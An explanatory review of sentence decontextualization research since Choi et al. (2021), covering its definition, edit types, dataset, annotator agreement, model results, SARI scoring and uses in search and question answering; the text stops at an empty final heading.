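# Decontextualization (Choi et al., 2021): rewriting extracted sentences so that they stand alone

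## What does it mean for a sentence to stand alone, and do people agree on it?

Decontextualization is the task of rewriting a sentence from a document so that someone who hasn't read the document can understand it, without changing what the sentence claims. Natural language processing systems routinely extract sentences from documents to answer search queries or assemble summaries, and these sentences often contain a pronoun or partial name that is clear only in the original context.

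A paragraph on the Wikipedia page "Croatia at the FIFA World Cup" begins with the five World Cups in which the Croatia national football team has appeared since independence in 1991. A later sentence begins "Their best result thus far was reaching the 2018 final" and then gives the outcome, a 4-2 loss to France. A reader who sees only that sentence cannot tell whose result it is, or in which competition. The stand-alone version begins "The Croatia national football team's best result thus far in the FIFA World Cup" and leaves the rest unchanged. The first edit resolves a coreference, meaning that two expressions ("their" and the team's name) refer to the same thing. The second is a case of bridging, which adds a modifier, "in the FIFA World Cup", that the context implied for the noun phrase "best result".

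Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021), in *Decontextualization*, introduced the task with this example. Eunsol Choi did the work at Google and had moved to the University of Texas at Austin by the time it was published; the five co-authors were at Google Research. The term had already appeared in *ToTTo* (Parikh, Wang and colleagues, 2020), a dataset of over 120,000 training examples for describing Wikipedia tables in words, where "decontextualization" was one step in the annotation. Annotators took an existing Wikipedia sentence, deleted whatever the table did not support, and then replaced an ambiguous subject with a name, so that "she" became "Gabriele Becker", a German sprinter. They could make at most one replacement, because annotators given more freedom clarified too much. Readers of a *ToTTo* sentence still have the table, whereas Choi and colleagues asked what a sentence needs when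 the reader has nothing else.

### The definition

Their Definition 1 concerns a sentence s and its context c. A sentence s′ is a valid decontextualization of s if:

1. s′ is interpretable in the empty context, and
2. s′ has the same truth-conditional meaning in the empty context as s has in c.

The context is the sequence of sentences before s, and the empty context has no sentences. The truth-conditional meaning of a sentence is what must be the case for it to be true, as used in its context. The Croatia sentence is true only if the team has never done better at a World Cup than in 2018 and lost that year's final 4-2 to France.

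Choi and colleagues deliberately use the narrow term "truth-conditional meaning", since people convey much more than the truth conditions of their sentences. The philosopher H. P. Grice used the word implicature for what a speaker suggests without stating it, and Choi and colleagues don't require a rewrite to preserve implicatures. In their example, Susan asks whether Croatia has ever won the World Cup, and Jon replies with the sentence about the 2018 final. On their analysis, the truth-conditional meaning of Jon's reply is the proposition about Croatia's best result, and the implicature is that Croatia has never won, which answers Susan's question.

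The example is slightly flawed because a team whose best result is a lost final cannot have won the tournament. Susan's answer therefore follows from the literal content of the reply, and any faithful rewrite would preserve it. Wayne Davis's *Implicature*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, has a better example. Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and Barb says that she has to work. She means that she is not going, but she has not said so, and she could cancel the suggestion by adding that she might be able to leave early. Someone rewriting Barb's reply for a stranger would have to replace "I" with "Barb" but could leave out the implied refusal.

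The rewrite has to keep something close to what relevance theorists in linguistics call the explicature, which is the full proposition a sentence expresses once a hearer has filled in pronouns, words like "here" and "later", and other gaps from context. Both edits to the Croatia sentence fill in gaps of this kind. But there is disagreement about where filling in stops and suggestion starts. Davis discusses the sentence "Alice jumped", said just after the speaker has mentioned that Alice ran to the edge of a cliff. The linguist Robyn Carston counts "off the cliff" as part of the explicature. Davis counts it as an implicature, something suggested rather than said, because a speaker who knew that Alice had jumped up to a rescue helicopter would be misleading the hearer but not lying. An annotator who writes "Alice jumped off the cliff" therefore preserves the meaning on Carston's view and adds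 to it on Davis's. Bridging edits in general are close to this border, although adding "in the FIFA World Cup" seems to preserve the meaning on either view.

One phrase in the Croatia sentence depends on circumstances and yet stays in the rewrite: "thus far". Choi and colleagues separate the document context from the time, place and culture in which someone writes or reads a sentence, and they assume that decontextualization leaves all of those alone. If T(s, c, e) stands for the truth-conditional meaning of s in document context c and outside circumstances e, the requirement is

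T(s′, ∅, e) = T(s, c, e).

The document disappears but e stays fixed, so "Thus far" needs no edit, because its meaning comes from the time of utterance and not from an earlier line of the article. This assumption is convenient, and it holds when a system shows the rewrite to a user straight away. It is weaker when a system stores the sentence and someone reads it after another World Cup has been played. *TriQua* (2026), a later paper on checking facts in generated text, includes instructions for an automatic judge of self-containedness, which treat expressions of relative time such as "currently" and "next year" as pointers to missing context.

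The definition also doesn't quite match how the annotation was done. It limits c to the sentences before s, but the annotators saw the entire Wikipedia page, including its title, its section headings and everything after s. In the pilots, the page title was crucial, section headings were often necessary, and annotators marked 10–20% of examples as requiring the full document. *A Question Answering Framework for Decontextualizing User-facing Snippets from Scientific Documents* (Newman, Soldaini et al., 2023) restates the definition with c as a representation of the source document, such as its full text, which is closer to what the 2021 annotators were doing.

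### Six kinds of edit

Choi and colleagues sorted the edits into six types and counted them by hand in 200 examples. The shares below are out of all 200, including sentences that needed no edit and those that small edits couldn't fix.

| Edit | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun or noun-phrase swap | "The copper statue" becomes "The Statue of Liberty" | 40.5% |
| Bridging (a modifier for one noun phrase) | "In all fights" gains "in the Ultimate Fighting Championship" | 13% |
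| Name completion | "Meg" becomes "Megan 'Meg' Griffin" | 11.5% |
| Addition of background | "Charles Darwin" gains "an English naturalist and biologist" | 10% |
| Global scoping (a modifier for the whole sentence) | A sentence about a film's Palme d'Or gains "at the 2018 Cannes Film Festival" | 7% |
| Discourse-marker removal | "For instance" disappears from a sentence about Alaska | 3.5% |

Swaps and name completions are straightforward, such as replacing "their" in the Croatia sentence. Removing discourse markers seems odder, because it deletes words from a sentence whose meaning is supposed to stay the same. Suppose the Croatia article had continued with the sentence "However, they lost 4-2 to France". "However" doesn't affect whether that sentence is true. It signals a contrast with the previous sentence, and once that sentence is gone, there is nothing to contrast with. Grice treated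 what such words contribute as conventional implicature, which comes from the meaning of the word but isn't part of what the speaker strictly says.

Some discourse markers are riskier to delete than "however". Choi and colleagues also name "therefore" as a candidate for deletion, but someone who says "The queen is English and therefore brave", which is close to Grice's own example, is committed to the idea that bravery follows from being English. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Implicature*, Davis reports that the philosopher Kent Bach takes such content to be part of what the speaker says. Davis himself doubts that all conventional implicature is irrelevant to truth, since "Tom cheated again" is true only if Tom cheated before. If Bach is right, deleting "therefore" can remove part of the claim, but the problem is small because markers are deleted in only 3.5% of examples.

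Adding background is a larger one. The original sentence credits Charles Darwin with an early idea about emotions, and the rewrite adds that he was an English naturalist and biologist. If Darwin had been Welsh, the original could still be true, but the rewrite would contain a falsehood. So the rewrite appears to have stronger truth conditions than the original, which condition 2 rules out. Davis gives the example "Ravel, a Spaniard, wrote Spanish-style music" and argues that the speaker only implies that Ravel was a Spaniard, so a speaker who knew Ravel was French would be misleading but not lying. If the phrase between the commas is not part of what is said, the rewrite can still meet condition 2. But this relies on a contested theory, and anyone checking the rewritten sentence still has one more fact to look up. Choi and colleagues call these edits optional and justify them by readability,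 not by the definition. Later fact-checking researchers instead asked for minimality, which means adding only the information a claim needs to be unambiguous.

### Sentences that will not come loose

Before editing a sentence, annotators decided whether it was feasible or infeasible to decontextualize. Feasible sentences include those that already stand alone, such as one on Émilie du Châtelet's hypothesis about the conservation of energy. For sentences that did not, the instructions allowed only minor changes, which meant copying in a few phrases from the document or deleting a few from the sentence. Annotators labeled a sentence infeasible if these changes were not enough to make it stand alone.

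For example, a sentence on the thermodynamic temperature page begins "The metals' ratios are even greater" and gives a typical range of 400 to 1200 times. The ratio is the heat needed to melt a substance divided by the heat needed to warm the same mass of the liquid by one degree, and "even greater" compares the metals' ratios with that of ice, which is about 80. No noun phrase could supply all of that. A faithful rewrite would have to include nearly all of the preceding sentence, whereas the Croatia sentence lacked only two names. Sentences from the middle of a story fail for a similar reason.

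Annotators sometimes disagreed about whether a sentence could be made to stand alone. The page on the constellation Gemini has a sentence in which Castor dies and Pollux begs Zeus to make him immortal. The sentence names everyone it mentions, but it is one step in a longer tale, and at least one annotator marked it infeasible. Two others thought it needed only the words "In Greek mythology" at the front. Their edit fits Definition 1 because it preserves the sentence's truth conditions. Inside the article, the sentence accurately reports a myth, but without the added words it reads as a false claim about the world. The opposing judgment seems to rest on whether a fragment of a story is worth reading alone, which Definition 1 does not mention.

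### The dataset

Choi and colleagues drew their sentences from English Wikipedia through Natural Questions, a question-answering benchmark that pairs questions with Wikipedia pages and short answers. They picked questions at random and, for each one, took the sentence that contained the short answer and a second sentence from anywhere on the same page. They excluded sentences from "Plot" sections, the first sentence of any page, and sentences from one-sentence paragraphs. Plot sentences are often infeasible to decontextualize, and first sentences usually need no edit, so the exclusions left fewer sentences of both kinds.

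The dataset has 11,290 training examples, 1,945 development examples and 1,945 test examples. Each training example has one human reference, and each development or test example has five. The 28 annotators were native English speakers in the United States, and 11 of them labeled more than a thousand examples each. The authors labeled 100 examples themselves as an expert set.

| | Feasible, edited | Feasible as is | Infeasible |
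|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 60% | 31% | 9% |
| Development | 67% | 21% | 12% |
| Test | 68% | 20% | 12% |
| Expert | 63% | 26% | 12% |

The training set differs slightly from the rest of the data, possibly because the annotation interface changed partway through. More importantly, the authors designed the selection so that simple edits would be enough for about 90% of examples. The low share of infeasible sentences is partly a result of that design, so it doesn't show how common such sentences are in written English.

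Each annotation took four minutes on average, so the roughly 30,700 references took around 2,000 hours of work. *Get the gist?* (2023) tries to do the task from a handful of examples, citing the expense of annotation and doubt that such data transfers to other domains. *Improving Zero-shot Sentence Decontextualisation with Content Selection and Planning* (2025) still describes the dataset as a widely used benchmark and evaluates a new method on it.

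### How far people agree

On whether a sentence is feasible, pairs of crowd annotators gave the same label 85% of the time. That sounds high. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement one would expect by chance, was only 0.30, and it was 0.51 among the experts. Kappa is

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ the chance agreement. If 12% of labels are "infeasible", as in the test set, two people who labeled at random in those proportions would agree 0.88² + 0.12² ≈ 79% of the time. An observed 85% then gives a kappa of about 0.29, so the two published figures fit together. The same arithmetic yields a blunter number: when one annotator calls a sentence infeasible, a second annotator does so a little over a third of the time. People agree that most of these sentences can stand alone after a small edit. They agree much less about which ones cannot. Choi and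 colleagues put the crowd's lower kappa down to more varied backgrounds, and to some annotators with a loose idea of "stand alone" who tried to rewrite everything.

*From Articles to Premises* (Sahitaj, Kolanowski et al., 2026) found the same pattern. A language model rewrote sentences from articles by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, and two annotators with a fact-checking background rated 100 of the rewrites for self-containedness on a three-point scale. Raw agreement was 0.87, but Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, was only 0.255 because both annotators gave most items the top mark. On a second batch, which the model had composed more freely from whole articles, raw agreement fell to 0.835 while alpha rose to 0.474. When ratings are this skewed, the two measures need to be read together.

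Agreement on the wording is lower still. When Choi and colleagues compared single edits across annotators, only about 32.5% of one person's edits matched any of the others'. Yet four of the authors read 100 crowd annotations and judged 88% valid in both content and form. They were grading their own dataset, and the sample presumably included sentences that needed no edit. Even so, the gap between 32.5% and 88% is so wide that most of it must be legitimate variety rather than error.

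The Croatia example shows this variety. Choi and colleagues write "The Croatia national football team's best result" in one place and "Croatia's best result" in their discussion of Jon's reply. Both satisfy the definition, which refers to "a" valid decontextualization and so allows more than one. Annotators also differed in how much they added. One changed "The competition" to "The American Baking Competition", while another also explained that this was a reality television series. Which annotator is right depends on what the reader already knows. The guidelines made no explicit assumption about that and told annotators to use their best judgment.

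This looks like the main source of disagreement, since whether a sentence is interpretable depends on who reads it. Later authors have tried to specify that reader. The instructions in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) keep both conditions of Definition 1 and test interpretability by asking whether a person who read only the claim would have questions, and whether the source clearly answers any of them. The judge in *TriQua* reads as a "naive reader" but makes an exception for things everyone knows, such as the Moon. It is unclear whether that exception covers Charles Darwin.

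### Outside the encyclopedia

The dataset uses Wikipedia because its contributors write for a general audience and assume little background knowledge, so it matters less what a particular reader knows. In a pilot, Choi and colleagues found news and fiction substantially harder, because the context a reader needs there has a more complex structure than a missing name. They also thought social media posts difficult, because these depend on very specific social situations. Even within Wikipedia, crowd workers had more trouble with medical and mathematical articles than with those on popular history and culture, because understanding an unfamiliar term may require several paragraphs of explanation or knowledge that the page doesn't supply.

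Newman and colleagues found that snippets from scientific articles need more context than Wikipedia sentences. The paragraph and the titles are enough to make 80–90% of the Wikipedia sentences stand alone, but only 20% of the scientific snippets, or 50% with the abstract added. They also asked five computer science researchers to rewrite both kinds by hand. The researchers averaged 88 seconds on a Wikipedia sentence and 299 seconds on a scientific snippet. Four of the five ran into chains in the scientific snippets, where the passage that explained one unfamiliar term contained another. None of them met a chain in the Wikipedia sentences, though five people is a small sample.

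Scientific text also makes it harder to avoid deciding who the reader is. Suppose a snippet mentions a speech corpus followed by a bare citation number. For a person questioning an AI research assistant, the title of the cited paper could be the right addition. In a tool that already displays the titles of citing and cited papers, a short description of the corpus would be more useful. Newman and colleagues concluded that the best rewrite here depends more on the application than on the snippet. When two of the co-authors judged the study's own human-written reference rewrites, they found only 42% acceptable. The two agreed on 70% of the snippets they both judged.

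## How well can a model do the rewriting?

Choi and colleagues built two systems to rewrite sentences. One reuses an existing program for resolving coreference and needs no examples of the task. The other is a language model that they trained further (fine-tuned) on the 11,290 training examples. Both systems take only the page title, the section titles and the paragraph around the sentence as input. Adding the page's first paragraph did not help.

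### The two systems

The coreference system uses SpanBERT-Large, a publicly available model that groups the expressions in a text into clusters, each referring to one thing. For each cluster with a member in the target sentence, the system replaces the first such member with the earliest longer member in the preceding text, if there is one. In the Croatia example, "Their" should share a cluster with "Croatia national football team", so the name should replace the pronoun. But the system cannot delete a "however", and it cannot add "in the FIFA World Cup", because that phrase isn't another name for anything in the sentence.

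Choi and colleagues trained T5, a Google language model that turns one text into another, in two sizes, T5-Base and the much larger T5-11B (about 11 billion parameters). For each input, the model generates a category and then a sentence. The category is "unnecessary" (the sentence already stands alone), "feasible" or "infeasible". If it is "feasible", the model rewrites the sentence. Otherwise, it repeats the original.

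T5-11B matched the annotators' feasible-or-infeasible labels 89% of the time. This is less impressive than it sounds, since a program that always answers "feasible" gets 88%. The model answered "infeasible" for 5% of sentences and the annotators for 12%. If x is the share of cases where the model and an annotator both did so, then

(1 − 0.05 − 0.12 + x) + x = 0.89,

which makes x about 0.03. So an annotator would agree with roughly 60% of the model's "infeasible" verdicts, but the model missed about three quarters of the annotators' own. Kappa is about 0.30, the same as between pairs of crowd annotators. There may not have been much more to learn from labels that noisy. T5-Base answered "infeasible" far too often, for 20% of sentences, and reached only 77%.

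### Scoring by shared words

The simplest metric is exact match, the share of outputs identical to one of the human references, ignoring capitals, articles and punctuation. A model that just copies every sentence still scores 36% on the test set, because at least one annotator often left the sentence unchanged.

Choi and colleagues therefore relied mainly on SARI, a metric introduced for text simplification systems in *Optimizing Statistical Machine Translation for Simplification* (Xu, Napoles and colleagues, 2016). SARI compares the output with both the original sentence and the references. An added word counts as right if it is in the output and a reference but not in the original. A deleted word counts as right if it is in the original but missing from both the output and a reference. The standard version also credits words that a system rightly kept, and averages the three parts (*SiTSE*,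 2024). Choi and colleagues left out the score for kept words and reported additions and deletions separately.

Take the original "Their best result thus far was reaching the 2018 final" and a reference that begins "Croatia's best result thus far in the FIFA World Cup". The reference adds five words: "Croatia's", "in", "FIFA", "World" and "Cup" ("the" is already in the original). Suppose a system only replaces "Their" with "Croatia's". Everything it added is in the reference, so its precision is 1. It added one word of the five, so its recall is 1/5. The F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is

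2 × 1 × 0.2 / (1 + 0.2) ≈ 0.33.

That low score is fair, because a reader still can't tell which competition the sentence is about. But if the system writes "The Croatia national football team's best result thus far in the FIFA World Cup", the rewrite that Choi and colleagues themselves give, it adds eight words, four of which are in the reference. Precision is then 1/2, recall is 4/5 and F1 is 0.62, so a faultless rewrite loses more than a third of the marks for using a longer name. Having several references reduces the problem, but human rewriters still score only 56 out of 100 against one another.

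The test results cover sentences that at least three of the five annotators thought were feasible to decontextualize. To measure human performance, Choi and colleagues scored the median-length rewrite of each sentence against the other annotators' rewrites.

| | Sentences edited | Length added | Exact match | Exact match where every reference has an edit | SARI-add F1 (precision/recall) | SARI-delete F1 |
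|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the input | 0% | 0% | 36% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Coreference | 42% | 8% | 38% | 13% | 23 (50/15) | 36 |
| T5-11B | 61% | 13% | 52% | 32% | 43 (69/31) | 47 |
| Human | 77% | 23% | 44% | 28% | 56 (64/49) | 58 |

T5-11B scores higher than the human on exact match, 52% to 44%, but lower on SARI-add, 43 to 56. Both results come from its editing less. It leaves more sentences unchanged, which often matches the one annotator who did the same. Its edits are also shorter, and a rewrite with one changed name has fewer ways to differ from a reference than a rewrite with three changes. That would explain why it keeps a small lead on exact match even where every reference has an edit. Its SARI-add score is lower because it supplies only 31% of the words the references add, against 49% for the human, although the words it does add are at least as likely as the human's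 to be in the references.

### What human judges found

Two of the authors also read 100 pairs of rewrites in random order, one by T5-11B and one by an annotator. They judged 67.5% of the model's rewrites to be sufficiently and correctly decontextualized, compared with 78.5% of the human ones. They rated 88% of the model's rewrites as fluent, compared with 84.5% of the human ones. Both judges had a preference on 40 pairs. They agreed on 37 of these, preferring the human rewrite in 24 and T5-11B's in 13.

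The sample of 100 included only sentences that T5-11B had chosen to edit, so it left out those that the model wrongly copied unchanged. The model's low recall suggests that there were many of these. The true gap between the model and people on sentences that need an edit was therefore probably wider than 11 points.

People and the model made similar mistakes. Both sometimes failed to replace a general noun phrase with a specific name, or to add a missing modifier or date. T5-11B also relied heavily on the page title, and sometimes failed to clarify a name that didn't belong to the page's main subject. Choi and colleagues noticed very few invented facts.

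Mohri, Andor and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Reject with a Fixed Predictor*, checked more closely for wrong edits by labeling 2,000 rewrites of random Wikipedia sentences. The rewrites came from mT5-XXL, a similar model fine-tuned on the same task. A rewrite passed if the information it added was correct and its deletions were harmless, and 11% failed. Another 38% were probably right but had support only in the page's title or subtitle. For example, the model expanded "Taylor" to "Goldie Taylor" on the page about Goldie Taylor, although the paragraph alone could have been about a relative. Mohri and colleagues counted such cases as correct. They did not check whether the rewrite had resolved everything, which may be why their 89% pass rate is so much higher than the 67.5% of 2021. If so, these models omit needed information more often than they add wrong information.

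An application can also withhold doubtful rewrites. Mohri and colleagues trained a second model to accept or reject each output of the first. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong rewrite and c for a rejection, the best policy is to accept a rewrite only when its probability of being correct is above 1 − c. Minimizing that penalty directly is computationally intractable, so they trained the rejector on a smooth function that is never smaller than the penalty. With c = 0.07, the rejector kept 90.6% of the rewrites and cut the error rate among them from 11% to 5.1%. About two-thirds of the rewrites it discarded were wrong. A rejector trained with the usual classification loss had to discard more than a third of the rewrites to reach the same error rate.

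### Prompting instead of training

By 2023, general language models could attempt the task from instructions and a few examples. In *Get the gist?*, Benjamin Kane and Lenhart Schubert used OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo in a chain of steps that follow the edit types from the 2021 paper. At each step, the model is given 20 examples, brackets the phrases that need an edit, and then replaces only those phrases. A simple program checks whether the text outside the brackets has changed much, and if it has, the model tries again. Running 1,000 test sentences cost about $20.

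GPT-3.5 scored poorly on word overlap. Its exact match was 10%, SARI-add 31 and SARI-delete 21, all far below T5-11B. It edited 91% of sentences, whereas people edited 78%. But when the two authors judged 100 outputs, they accepted 74.5% as valid, against 87.5% of the human rewrites, and each had no preference in most pairs. GPT-3.5 was thus 13 points behind people, while T5-11B had been 11 points behind. This comparison is rough because the judges and samples were different, but the two systems differ much more in overlap scores than in human judgments.

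However, Kane and Schubert used a lenient test. They told the judges that a rewrite was valid if a reader could understand it without context, which is only the first condition of the 2021 definition. In one of their examples of a good output, the original sentence says that the Geronimo Stilton children's books credit the title character as the author, and that Elisabetta Dami thought of the idea. GPT-3.5's rewrite is easy to understand, but it adds that she "is the actual author of the series", which neither the original sentence nor the context printed with it supports.

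Scientific text was harder for prompted models, as it had been for people. Newman and colleagues split the task into three prompts. The model first writes questions that a reader of the snippet would need answered, then answers them from the paper, then adds the answers to the snippet in square brackets so that readers can see what is new. The best version of this method scored 0.146 on SARI-add, compared with 0.103 for GPT-4 given the whole paper in a single prompt. This is the 41.7% relative improvement that Newman and colleagues highlight. But an older model, text-davinci-003, scored 0.135 with a single prompt and a shorter extract from the paper. Two of the co-authors found 38% of the three-step rewrites convincing and 33% of the single-prompt ones, but with 60 samples this difference could easily be due to chance.

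When Newman and colleagues gave text-davinci-003 human-written questions and answers and left it only the rewriting, SARI-add rose to 0.527. The answers helped more than the questions. They concluded that models rewrite well but struggle to work out what information is missing and find it. That seems right, although the increase exaggerates the difference between these abilities. The people who wrote the reference rewrites had instructions to include everything in those same answers, so the model was given many of the words that would raise its SARI score.

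### Telling the model what is unclear

In September 2025, Zhenyun Deng, Yulong Chen and Andreas Vlachos returned to the Wikipedia test set in *Improving Zero-shot Sentence Decontextualisation with Content Selection and Planning*. Their method has four prompts:

1. Split the sentence and its paragraph into elementary discourse units, which are short, roughly clause-sized pieces of text.
2. Pick out the units in the sentence that depend on context.
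3. For each of these, select the units in the paragraph that clarify it, for instance by giving background, a time or a cause.
4. Rewrite the sentence, enriching each unclear unit in turn with the units selected for it.

In the sentence about the Statue of Liberty, the method links the unclear unit, "The copper statue", to "The Statue of Liberty" and to two units that give the location. The first three prompts include ten examples each, so the method is "zero-shot" only in that the last prompt contains no example rewrites.

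| | SARI |
|---|---|
| T5-11B, fine-tuned | 0.52 |
| T5-Base, fine-tuned | 0.48 |
| Coreference | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o, four prompts | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, four prompts | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o, one plain prompt | 0.37 |

In an extra experiment, Deng and colleagues gave GPT-4o the unclear units together with the whole paragraph, without first selecting content, and it scored 0.485. Selecting content raised the score to 0.488, and enriching the units one by one raised it to 0.499. So nearly nine tenths of the improvement over the plain prompt came from pointing the model to the unclear parts, or from the fuller instructions that went with them.

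T5, a 2021 model trained on 11,000 examples, scores higher than GPT-4o in the table, but there are reasons to doubt that it rewrites better. GPT-4o's plain prompt is two sentences long. It asks for a rewrite close to the original but gives no example of how much to add, whereas T5 had learned the annotators' habits from thousands of cases. The wording of a prompt also seems to matter a great deal. Newman and colleagues tested their question-and-answer method on the same Wikipedia data and found it about one point worse than a single detailed prompt, while Deng and colleagues put that method at 0.43, well above their plain prompt.

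The input may also have differed. Deng and colleagues describe the context as the paragraph and don't mention the page title, which Choi et al. had found crucial in their 2021 pilots. Several of the failures Deng and colleagues published seem to result from a missing title. One output still begins "The series is generally praised", where the reference has *Game of Thrones*. Another describes the nine leagues of a video game without naming the game, *Clash Royale*.

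SARI also penalizes rewrites that are longer than the references, which add only about six words from the context on average. For the copper statue, the annotator only substituted the name. The four-prompt method also added that the statue stands on Liberty Island in New York Harbor. That location is correct but unnecessary, and SARI penalizes it as it would an invented one. A low score can therefore mean that a rewrite is wrong, too long or worded differently from the reference. Choi and colleagues had already warned on their conference poster that it is hard to separate good rewrites from bad ones with such measures.

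The 2025 numbers are also not on the same scale as those from 2021. The coreference system scored 23 for additions and 36 for deletions in 2021, and no average of those two can reach 41. Deng and colleagues describe SARI as also covering kept words, so they presumably used the standard version. Counting kept words can raise the score of a system that changes little. *Discourse-Aware Text Simplification* (2023) makes a similar point about systems that only split sentences, which start out with high scores on three of SARI's five components. Deng and colleagues give no score for human rewriters or for copying the input, so it is unclear how good 0.50 is. Their human evaluation covered the splitting into units, not the finished rewrites.

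GPT-4o dates from 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced it. No model released in 2026 appears to have a published score on this test set. The gap between 0.37 and 0.52 is therefore weak evidence about GPT-4o and almost none about current models.

### Recent practice

Researchers who need stand-alone sentences now mostly prompt a model to write them. *FaithLens* (2025), which detects statements that a source doesn't support, uses a short prompt that gives two examples and asks the model to change as little as possible. *AraDynFact* (2026), a test of factual knowledge in Arabic, cites the 2021 work as an inspiration but prompts Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, for every step.

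Sahitaj and colleagues give the model the full fact-checking article, so a missing title is no longer a problem. In their example, "He took office in 2019" becomes "Volodymyr Zelenskyy took office as President of Ukraine in May 2019". The task calls for additions like the name and the office, but "May", like the added background about Darwin, could be false even if the original sentence is true.

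Methods for checking rewrites have also changed. *TriQua* uses an automatic judge that can spot leftover pointers, such as "the study" or "another", without a reference rewrite. Other researchers judge a rewrite by whether it changes the result of a fact-check. Scanning for pointers avoids penalizing a good rewrite for its wording, but it would miss the error in the Zelenskyy sentence because "May" is clear. Catching that error requires comparing the rewrite with the original sentence.

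## What do stand-alone sentences add to question answering, search and attribution?

### Answers for people to read

A search engine that finds an answer in an article can show the user the sentence containing it or the whole paragraph. Choi and colleagues tested whether people prefer a decontextualized sentence to either of these. For each of 150 questions, they prepared all three versions with the short answer highlighted. They asked raters to imagine reading on a small screen, such as a phone. Raters saw two versions at a time and chose one or said they liked both equally. Each pairing received about ten ratings per question.

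| A vs. B | Prefer A | Prefer B | No preference | Log-odds of A (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite vs. original sentence | 730 | 426 | 364 | 0.85 (0.4 to 1.3) |
| Rewrite vs. paragraph | 850 | 456 | 234 | 0.55 (0.1 to 1.0) |
| Original sentence vs. paragraph | 741 | 505 | 274 | 0.31 (−0.2 to 0.8) |

The bar chart on Choi and colleagues' conference poster seems to swap the 426 and the 364 in the first row, but the rewrite is well ahead in either order.

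If p is the probability that someone with a preference picks A, the log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)). Log-odds of 0.85 therefore mean

p = 1 / (1 + e^−0.85) ≈ 0.70,

so a typical rater facing a typical question prefers the rewrite to the original about 70% of the time. Against the paragraph, the figure is about 63%. The third interval includes zero, so the study does not establish that people prefer an unedited sentence to a paragraph, although 741 ratings went that way and only 505 went the other.

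The intervals are wide because the ratings are not independent. Some raters consistently chose sentences because they valued brevity, and others consistently did the opposite. On some questions every rater preferred the sentence. Choi and colleagues therefore fitted the model

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β + u_r + v_q,

where u_r is the leaning of rater r and v_q that of question q. The log-odds in the table are estimates of β, the preference that remains after allowing for both.

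Choi and colleagues measured the 70% figure only on questions where annotators had found an edit necessary, and they showed raters the annotators' rewrites, not a model's.

In one case the rewrite clearly lost to the full paragraph. The question was when "The Rising of the Moon" was written, and the source sentence dates the ballad's circulation to about 1865. The rewrite added that it is an Irish ballad about a battle between the United Irishmen and the British Army. Choi and colleagues blame this irrelevant addition, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the original sentence also lost to the paragraph, though by a smaller margin. The paragraph has just one more sentence, which gives 1867 as the earliest verifiable date of publication, and raters probably wanted that date as well.

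In another, more worrying example, someone asks when England last got to the quarter-finals of the World Cup, and the rewritten sentence states that the team reached them nine times, most recently in 2002 and 2006. In the article, this sentence begins "Other than that" and follows a line about fourth-place finishes in 1990 and 2018. A team that finishes fourth has got past the quarter-finals, so the answer is 2018. The annotator removed "Other than that" as if it were a harmless discourse marker, which made a true sentence false. Of the three examples that Choi and colleagues published, raters preferred the rewrite to the paragraph most strongly in this one, although they could have seen the mistake from the paragraph. The study measured how useful an answer looks, and people who don't already know the answer can't easily tell when it is wrong.

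Rewriting can also repair summaries made of extracted sentences. *Concise Answers to Complex Questions* (Potluri, Xu and Choi, 2023) shortens paragraph-length answers, most of them from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five, by keeping only the key sentences. In one answer, the key sentence begins "When these parts send conflicting information", which makes little sense without the earlier explanation that the brain senses motion through the eyes, ears and muscles. A T5 model trained on the 2021 dataset replaced "these parts" with "the eyes, ears, and muscles".

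Crowd workers judged summaries of 175 answers. For the 63 answers where the decontextualization model changed the extracted sentences, rewriting raised the share of summaries that fully answered the question from 56.6% to 70.4%, and the share judged fluent from 83.6% to 93.7%. GPT-3, which wrote summaries in its own words, scored 71.4% and 94.1%. Across all 175 answers, 67% of the extracted summaries were fluent, adequate and faithful after rewriting, up from 60% before. GPT-3 also scored 67%.

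The comparison with GPT-3, which ended in a tie, slightly favored the extracts because people had picked the key sentences by hand. GPT-3 had only the question, the full answer and a target number of sentences, and its summaries were about a third shorter. Decontextualization can't supply an argument that the extract left out. Potluri and colleagues examined 60 fluent summaries that had failed and found that about 60% needed more sentences from the original answer.

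### Cheaper search

The other experiment by Choi and colleagues used rewritten sentences as retrieval units, the pieces of text that a search system indexes and returns. These units are often paragraphs or windows of 100 words. Question-answering systems of the time ran a quick search over them, and then a larger model read the best ones alongside the question. This reading took most of the computation. Short units take less computation to read, but they are more likely to lack the name or date that connects them to the question.

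Choi and colleagues took about 7,000 Wikipedia pages associated with Natural Questions queries and ran T5-11B over their 868,000 sentences. The model rewrote about 60% of them and left the rest alone. In one sentence, for example, "Bush" became "George H.W. Bush". The search method was TF-IDF, which ranks texts by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. The cost of reading a unit of c tokens with a question of q tokens was

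(q + 1 + c)²,

where the 1 is a separator. The square reflects the way a transformer compares every token with every other.

With a 10-token question, a 100-token window takes 111² = 12,321 units of computation and a 30-token sentence takes 41² = 1,681, so a model can process about seven sentences with the computation needed for one window. Rewriting reduces this saving somewhat because it lengthens the sentence. If the sentence grows to 34 tokens, in line with the 13% that T5-11B added on the test set, it takes 45² = 2,025 units, and the model can process six.

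For each question, Choi and colleagues added up the costs of the units in ranked order until they reached one that contained the answer. They then counted the share of questions solved within a given budget. Sentences did better than paragraphs or windows, and rewritten sentences did better than the originals. Rewritten sentences performed nearly as well as 100-word windows at a tenth of the cost.

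This result is promising, but a unit counted as containing the answer if the answer's words appeared anywhere in it, so a sentence that mentions 2018 for an unrelated reason would count as a success. No model answered questions from the retrieved sentences, so the experiment doesn't show that a system would have answered more questions correctly. The formula for computation also leaves out running an 11-billion-parameter model over every sentence, and it favors short units. Much of a transformer's computation on texts this short grows in proportion to their length, and on that basis a window takes only 111/41 ≈ 2.7 times as much computation as a sentence. Still, rewriting helped even though every unit carried its page title, which already gave the unedited sentences some context.

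### From sentences to propositions

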